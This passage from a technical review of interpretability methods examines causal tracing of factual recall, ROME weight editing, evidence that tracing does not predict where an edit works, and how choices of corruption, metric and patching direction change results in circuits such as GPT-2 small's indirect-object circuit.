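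Park and Jo found the same early site, at the last subject token, in two diffusion models, LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, and Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights. But the effects were weaker. Among facts that the models predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak effect was 18–57% as high as that of LLaMA-3-8B, a conventional model of the same size, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. Recall in these diffusion models seems to be spread over more layers and positions.

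The exact layers vary. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the traces on Gemma-2-2B, where the gap between the effects of severing MLPs and severing attention is widest in layers 3 to 10. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak in Qwen3-8B moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

### From text to speech

In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model recalls a fact in the same way when the question is spoken rather than written. They studied SpiritLM, which extends the text model Llama 2 with tokens that represent short stretches of sound. They converted the prompts from the original tracing study into synthetic speech and kept those that SpiritLM answered correctly or nearly so. To add noise to the subject, they located it in the recording with software that matches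 each word to a time range.

With written prompts, SpiritLM's traces were almost identical to Llama 2's, so training on speech had preserved the text mechanism. With spoken prompts, the effects were much smaller and more spread out, though still visible around the subject in both MLPs and attention.

The weak trace doesn't prove that speech uses a different mechanism, because Modica and colleagues say they can't rule out noise from the experimental conditions or from the mapping between sounds and words. A spoken name also covers many tokens, so restoring one position may repair less of the name than it would in text. They studied one model and one synthetic voice dataset, and speech recognition software got 19% of the words in the recordings wrong.

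A second study, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chung, Dong and colleagues, 2026), traced Qwen2-Audio, which processes sound in a separate encoder before passing it to a language model. In the language model, the MLPs with the largest effects were in the middle layers, as in text models. In the encoder, the strongest hidden states were in the later layers, around 25 to 31, and the first word of the subject mattered more than the last. The MLP finding therefore holds better in this model than the finding about position.

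### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test storage by changing weights instead of activations, Meng and colleagues devised Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treat the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory. The vector that enters it is a key $k$, which identifies the subject, and the vector that leaves it is a value $v = Wk$, which holds the subject's properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME adds one new pair $(k_*, v_*)$:

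1. Find the key. Run the model on 50 texts that end with "Space Needle" and begin with different random words. In the chosen layer, read the vector that enters $W$ at the last subject token, and average over the texts to get $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Use gradient descent to search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
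3. Change the matrix. Find the new matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise fits the old pairs as closely as possible.

The third step needs no training, because the problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$. This factor is zero for keys unrelated to $k_*$ and large for keys that resemble it, so the edit affects similar subjects most. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

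The table compares ROME with fine-tuning (ordinary training on the new fact) on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of scores show how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the edited prompt and on rewordings of it. The last column shows how often the model still gives the old answer the higher probability for similar subjects, where that answer remains true.

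| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Any of these methods can make the model repeat a new answer. ROME was the only one in the table that made the model give that answer to reworded prompts but not to prompts about other subjects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit.

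ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the prompt "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" needs a separate edit. Human raters found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different tokens and layers. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and those in the middle layers generalised best, with a peak at layer 18. This roughly matched the location found by the traces, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

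### Tracing results do not predict where an edit works

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared results for each fact separately. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work better for facts for which tracing finds a strong effect at that layer.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each through the MLPs, five layers at a time. The tracing effect of a layer was the fraction of the lost probability that restoring it recovered, at whichever token gave the largest value. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers, and scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability it achieved:

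$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Causal tracing located many facts in layers well outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in GPT-J, such as layers 1–3 or 16–20, but the edits still worked on them. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

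ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for a trace to predict. Edits at the last layer fail because no attention layer comes after it to carry the edited output from the subject to the end of the prompt. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at this one layer.

The main result held even when the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Layer choice accounted for 27.9% of the variation in scores on reworded prompts, and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points. The result was similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

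Hase and colleagues considered whether inserting a false answer was the wrong kind of edit to compare with a trace, so they tried four other tasks, some much closer to what tracing does. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite score the layer explains alone, and how much the layer and the tracing effect explain together.

| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
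| Error injection | Make a false answer more likely | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although the subject is noisy | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

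The largest gain for any combination of task and method was 3.2 points, for fact forcing. Some relationship was likely there, because fact forcing uses the same noisy input and the same target as causal tracing. For erasure, the trace added almost nothing. That result is more informative, because knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to remove it.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

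Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that produce it. Suppose the MLPs in layers 10 to 14 each add one unit in the direction of "Seattle", and attention in later layers picks the city with the largest total. An edit at layer 6 that adds eight units in the direction of "Paris" changes the answer to "Paris", because eight is more than five. The same edit at layer 16 also works, provided attention hasn't yet read the subject.

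Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, in which an edit at one layer overrides what the model has accumulated in others. On their account, many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. They find this surprising because, if later layers depend on receiving the right input, it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They cite work by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that swapping layers can badly damage a model, though Meng and colleagues had cited the same work for nearly the opposite point.

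ROME's second step makes overriding easy because it searches for whatever vector will produce the new answer from the chosen layer. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) showed that such a search reveals little about location. They started from an earlier method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding fixed vectors to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes could read truthfulness from them. With those vectors, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did many of the random sets. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

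These edits targeted truthfulness, which is broader than a single fact, and changed attention heads rather than MLPs, but the lesson still applies fairly directly to ROME. A successful edit shows that a location can control the output, but without a comparison at other locations, it gives little reason to think the original information was stored there.

### Replies and later evidence

One reply is that Meng and colleagues never tied a fact to a single layer. If any middle MLP can hold any fact, as they conjectured, it shouldn't matter which of these layers an edit targets. This fits Hase's results within the middle range but doesn't explain why edits near the bottom and top of the network also reach high rewrite scores.

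Another reply is that traces may identify a good region on average even if they fail for individual facts. Park and Jo applied a four-layer edit at different depths in their two diffusion models and compared its success with the average trace. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers well above the traced ones. Tracing, gradients and MLP knockout agreed closely in both models, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain the low correlation.

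Chung and colleagues make the stronger claim that tracing is a useful guide for editing Qwen2-Audio. In the audio encoder, edits based on the first subject word, which had the larger traced effect, scored 72–73 out of 100, compared with 68–71 for the last word. But for each word they report scores only for the three layers that tracing ranked highest. Without results from low-ranked layers, we can't tell whether choosing layers by tracing works better than choosing them at random. Among the three reported layers, the top-ranked one scored best in only two of four comparisons.

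*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits at traced layers with edits at the last three layers of Gemma3. Tracing helped little, if at all. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at the traced layers and 94.8% at the last three. The traced layers did better on a finer test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9) but worse on a finer test of side effects (17.4 against 19.8).

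Single-layer results may also be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the trace for the Eiffel Tower's location peaks at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, and the trace for the Space Needle's peaks at layer 18 or 14. These are only two facts, but a stored fact shouldn't move when the prompt is reworded, though the computation that retrieves it might. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further work that agrees with Hase and colleagues, and uses gradients instead of traces to choose the layer to edit.

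Hase and colleagues object to using a trace to decide which weights to change, but they don't dispute that it shows which states an answer depends on. They credit tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and note that ROME works better there than at other tokens. Park and Jo use tracing to study where recall happens, but choose which layers to edit by trying them.

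## Choices that change the result of a trace

Meng and colleagues chose to corrupt the subject with random noise, score each run by the probability of the correct answer, restore MLP outputs ten layers at a time, and patch clean values into a corrupted run. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven well-known studies, including Meng and colleagues', and found that no two were the same. All of these choices are defensible, but they can change the result of a trace.

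### Random noise or a real token

The main alternative to noise is a token swap, which replaces the subject with a similar one of the same length. "The Eiffel Tower is in" might become "The Colosseum is in", which gives the corrupted run a definite wrong answer, "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares both methods on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, much as in the original traces, but the peak hardly stood out with swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

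Swaps sometimes give a sharper map than noise. In GPT-J, they concentrated the effect up to four times more strongly than noise did for addition and subtraction, though the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because noise and swaps remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals. Swapping one for the other keeps that shared information, so restoring a state can only bring back what distinguishes the two. Noise also destroys the shared information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country the person leads. Patching then finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that respond to any political leader.

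Noise may also disrupt the mechanism under study. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit, or sub-network, that performs it. Its "name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and its "S-inhibition" heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

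Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either by swapping it for "Mary" or by adding noise. In the clean run, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". The swap reversed the roles of the two names, but noise left attention split between "Mary" (26%) and "John" (21%). Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend swaps wherever a suitable token exists. The amount of noise also matters, because with slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes still give the right answer.

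The choice of token to corrupt also changes the result. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers with every metric. They then corrupted "Mary" and the first "John", and found all three with five of six combinations of corruption method and metric, but none revealed the S-inhibition heads. A trace detects components that carry the information the corruption removes, so one corruption rarely exposes a whole circuit.

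### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The probability of the correct answer is the simplest score. The logit difference is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, before conversion to probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution $P$ with that of the clean run, and is zero when they are identical:

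$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P)=\sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

Suppose a model can output only "Paris", "Rome" or "the", and "Paris" is correct. The table shows what four patches to the corrupted run would do.

| Run | Logits for Paris, Rome, the | Probability of Paris | Logit difference | KL from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 0, 2 | 70.5% | 3 | 0 |
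| Corrupted | 0, 3, 2 | 3.5% | −3 | 2.01 |
| Patch raises Paris by 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 42.2% | 0 | 0.41 |
| Patch lowers Rome by 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 10.7% | 0 | 1.01 |
| Patch raises both cities by 2 | 2, 5, 2 | 4.5% | −3 | 2.28 |
| Patch lowers Paris by 2 | −2, 3, 2 | 0.5% | −5 | 3.39 |

A patch that raises the logit for "Paris" and one that lowers the logit for "Rome" each recover half of the logit difference. But after the second patch, the model's top answer is "the", with a probability of 79%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive. The corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery.

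Raising the logits of both cities by the same amount slightly increases the probability of "Paris", doesn't change the logit difference, and moves the output further from the clean run, as measured by KL divergence. The logit difference is therefore useful when the researcher wants to ignore components that promote any city.

Lowering the logit for "Paris" by two, a third of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, reduces its probability by only 3 percentage points because that probability was already low. Zhang and Nanda found the same problem in the IOI task. After a swap, the correct name had a probability of 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which meant below about −0.027. One head known to hurt performance scored −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability but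 found it when they measured logit difference.

The metric also affects how important the last subject token appears in a trace of factual recall. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers, then divided the total at this token by the total at the middle subject tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. With swaps, it was 4.33 and 1.22. The dominance of the last subject token in the original traces is therefore partly due to the use of probability as the metric.

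Both guides recommend logit difference over other metrics because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend roughly linearly on that sum. The same two-logit boost could raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda still advise computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the runs are done, and checking the two logits separately.

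To guard against patches that merely break the model in another way, *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a change of answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. Metrics that divide by the probability in the corrupted run can also distort results. Zhang and Nanda found that a tiny denominator in one such metric, from an earlier study of arithmetic, had greatly exaggerated the differences between layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, avoids a normalised metric because small logit changes affected that metric too much when the correct token was already suppressed.

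### One layer or a window

Restoring several layers together usually gives a clearer peak than restoring one. Zhang and Nanda tested whether a window's effect is just the sum of its layers' separate effects by restoring each MLP on its own and adding the results for neighbouring layers. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original traces, restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the corresponding sums. The single-layer map had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

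Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for why restoring a window of layers can have a larger effect than restoring the layers one at a time. Restoring a window may block corrupted information that gets past a single restored layer, or the layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

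### Noising and denoising

Causal tracing uses denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse with the same pair of prompts. The experimenter saves the activations from the corrupted run, then runs the clean prompt with one activation replaced by its corrupted value and checks whether the model still gives the correct answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose components A and B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a third component, C, combines them. The output is correct when C is 1.

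| How C combines A and B | C after denoising A | C after noising A |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, no recovery | 0 AND 1 = 0, answer lost |
| A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, full recovery | 0 OR 1 = 1, no damage |
| (A + B) / 2 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, half recovered | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, half lost |

In the AND circuit, A and B are each necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who only denoises would find C but miss both of its inputs. In the OR circuit, A and B are each sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who only noises would miss them. Noising and denoising agree when C averages its inputs, so the gap between them in the other two circuits reflects an interaction between A and B.

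Denoising one component can be sufficient to restore the answer even when the model normally needs earlier components too, because a clean activation contains the results of earlier clean computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean value already reflects what the head did. Denoising the head alone fails, because "Peace" is still corrupted.

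Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such structures in GPT-2 small by running circuit searches in both directions. They labelled connections that appeared only with noising as AND, only with denoising as OR, and with both as additive. To check these labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing just one OR connection did little. In the IOI task, the OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, which suggests that these components can substitute for one another.

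These labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more than the denoising search, many additive connections are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two totals about equal, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that every label is right.

### States the network never produces by itself

A patched run combines parts of two computations, and the network might never produce that combination on any real input. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc, gives (1, 1), which is outside it at a distance of about 1.41 from the centre.

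Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching some of a state's coordinates can produce a state outside the natural distribution, for almost any shape of that distribution. Their measurements showed that three common techniques also shifted states away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping a learned part of the state.

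Causal tracing copies a whole hidden state from a clean run, so the patched vector is one the model produces naturally. The combination of states is unnatural, however, because the upper layers receive a clean state at one position and noisy states at others. The split attention of the name mover heads suggests that this mismatch can matter in practice.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an unnatural state can mislead. The network adds up the outputs of three units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative, and assigns class A if the total is positive. Natural class-A states score 0.25 or 0.5 through the first or second unit, and natural class-B states score 0. When the researchers added the average difference between the classes to one class-B state, its score rose to 0.5, but entirely through the third unit, which no natural state activates. The rise alone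 therefore doesn't show that the network normally uses this difference. When they moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states, the effect disappeared. Adding the same difference to the other class-B state did produce a score through one of the first two units, so whether a patch uses a normal route can depend on the input.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patch produced the expected class when a separate context value was at most 0.75, but a third class when the value was between 0.75 and 1, even though no natural state would produce that class there. A patch that looks safe on the prompts a researcher tried may therefore behave differently on others.

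Some unnatural states are harmless. If a state deviates in a direction that later layers ignore, the output is the same, and a claim about the network's overall behaviour still stands. Grant and colleagues say that whether a deviation is harmful depends on the claim being made, and that they have no general method for identifying harmful cases. Their partial remedy, for techniques that learn which part of a state to swap, adds a training penalty that pulls patched states towards the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the deviation without making the interventions less accurate.

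A simpler precaution is to measure how unusual each patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a normal distribution to natural activations and flags patched ones more than 2 units from its centre. The distance accounts for how the activations vary together. If flagged activations also have a large effect, the library marks the result as less reliable. The threshold needs to grow with the size of the vector, because typical points in a $d$-dimensional normal distribution are about $\sqrt d$ units from the centre, or roughly 28 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

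### How often the choices change the conclusion

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's logit difference remained. The original study had reported 87%. Their scores ranged from below 0% to above 100% when they disabled connections instead of whole components, used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or treated all token positions alike. They argue that the method partly defines the task. For example, replacing activations with zeros removes the information that the next word should be a name, while replacing them with averages over similar prompts keeps it.

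Results also vary between prompts when the method stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that the effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. An average over many prompts is therefore an estimate and needs a margin of error.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often defensible choices lead to different conclusions about the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices, including the metric, the corruption and the rule for setting a circuit's size, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.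 The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of combinations. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%).

The 73.2% figure overstates disagreement about location because it counts two circuits in the same layers as different if one is larger. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27.1%, versus 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about location, though less than a single published circuit would suggest. Without these adjustments for size, using the same metric throughout lowered the rate only to 59.4%.

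The study has other limits as a guide to causal tracing. Mahale found the circuits with gradient-based methods rather than by patching every state. One metric supplied 52% of the usable combinations instead of the planned 25%, because the size rule rejected most circuits found with the other metrics. Fixing the corruption lowered the rate by only 2 percentage points, but all the options came from the original IOI study, which swapped names. The result therefore doesn't contradict the large difference Zhang and Nanda found between swaps and noise. The 73.2% figure also treats every combination as equally likely, although analysts choose some more often than others.

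### What to ask of a published trace

- **What exactly differs between the clean and corrupted prompts?** The trace can locate only the processing of that difference. If the researchers used noise, look for a repeat with a real token.
- **Which logits moved?** A recovery is more convincing if the score of the correct answer rose than if only the score of the wrong one fell.
- **Do the single layers show anything?** If only windows do, the trace supports a claim about a range of layers.
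- **Did the researchers patch in both directions?** In a map made only by denoising, a blank cell could still be half of an AND circuit.
- **How natural were the patched states?** Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, recommend recording these states as well as the outputs, and comparing designs only at matching intervention strengths. When they compared patching one component with patching two at once, the joint design appeared to be less informative in some respect in 105 of 185 runs. After they matched the strengths, the number fell to 9.
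- **How much does the effect vary between prompts?** Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the whole analysis on resampled sets of prompts and reporting how much the result changes.
- **When did the researchers choose their settings?** Settings fixed before they saw any results leave less room for picking the clearest map. Mahale would also have them report what share of the defensible settings supports the same claim.

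## Why the effects of single components do not add up

Noising and denoising can give the same component very different scores, and the effect of patching a group of components together can differ widely from the sum of the effects of patching each one alone. Researchers have studied both problems most closely in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

### The indirect-object circuit

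In the IOI task, a sentence introduces John and Mary, then names John again as the giver of something, and GPT-2 small has to complete it with "Mary", the recipient. A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does it. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average. Their corrupted prompts keep the rest of the sentence but use three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice.

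The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal the position of the first |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal, using the previous token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
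| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names to the output when the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they disabled the three they knew of at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers labelled the eight with the largest direct effect on the output as backups, although only four of these closely resembled name movers in the intact model.

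A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour and still be incomplete. For example, a model may run two interchangeable circuits in parallel while the explanation includes only one. To test for such gaps, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and compared the results. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced only small differences, but a greedy search found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference.

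### Four runs for one component

Let $a$ be the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one, and let $M(a)$ be a component's output on the clean prompt. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the score when the model runs on the clean prompt with that component's output taken from the corrupted run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define three quantities from the four possible runs:

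$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is the gain from making one component clean while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is the loss from corrupting one component while the rest stays clean. The interaction (INT) is the difference between these two effects, and shows how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

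Pearl called the PIE the "natural indirect effect", but Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later naming convention from epidemiology. The indirect effect in Meng and colleagues' traces is also a PIE, because causal tracing denoises.

Suppose the score is 1.0 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. It is 0.8 when only the component is clean, and 0.9 when only the component is corrupted. Then:

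- PIE = 0.8 − 0 = 0.8
- NIE = 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1
- INT = 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7

Denoising makes this component look crucial, while noising makes it look almost irrelevant. Both measurements are correct, because the component can produce most of the score alone and so can the rest of the model, whose pure direct effect (PDE) is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT = 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.0.

A ceiling on the later layers' output would produce exactly these numbers. If the component adds 0.8 towards the answer, the rest of the model adds 0.9, and the later layers pass on the sum only up to a maximum of 1, then the clean run gives 1.0 instead of 1.7. Without the ceiling, PIE and NIE would both be 0.8, and INT would be zero.

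### Why the residual stream creates interactions

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries information that bypasses the component. Patching replaces the component's output but leaves the bypassing information unchanged. Later layers apply normalisation, attention and MLPs to the sum of the two. These operations are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one term generally depends on the other.

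Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this dependence as a formula. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final score. If $\Psi$ is smooth, then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs. These derivatives measure how sharply the function curves. The interaction can be large when the prompts differ a lot and $\Psi$ is strongly curved. It is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if the later layers simply add the effects of the two changes, as an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) does.

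Normalisation alone is enough to break this additivity, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens it, which lowers the factor to $S'$ and amplifies what remains. If the head contributed $d$ directly to the correct logit and its replacement contributes nothing, the logit changes by

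$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

For example, if the logit is 10, the head's contribution is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head leaves 9.5, which rescaling raises to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that across many layers this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

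Interactions are mostly absent in Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from short programs and used to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, so an operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method that does well on these models may therefore do worse on a trained transformer.

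### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by PIE and by NIE on five tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means both measures order the heads identically, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. In the greater-than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | GPT-2 small | Lowest value reported for a larger model |
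|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 | – |
| IOI | The two names trade places | 0.919 | – |
| Gender bias | A gendered word instead of a profession | 0.603 | – |
| Greater-than | A starting year that ends in 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (GPT-2 XL) |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 | 0.15 (GPT-2 medium) |

The two IOI rows use the same model and task, so the choice of corrupted prompt alone accounts for the gap between 0.919 and 0.509. When the corrupted prompt is similar to the original, $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are small, and so is their interaction. This also explains why Vig and colleagues saw little interaction when they changed only "she" to "he".

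Similar prompts can hide parts of the mechanism, so they don't solve the problem. Under noising, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 when the two names are swapped, but one of these heads ranks second when three unrelated names are used.

### What each measure misses in the IOI circuit

The next table gives average effects, in logits, over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair uses unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks are out of 144.

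| Head | Class | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
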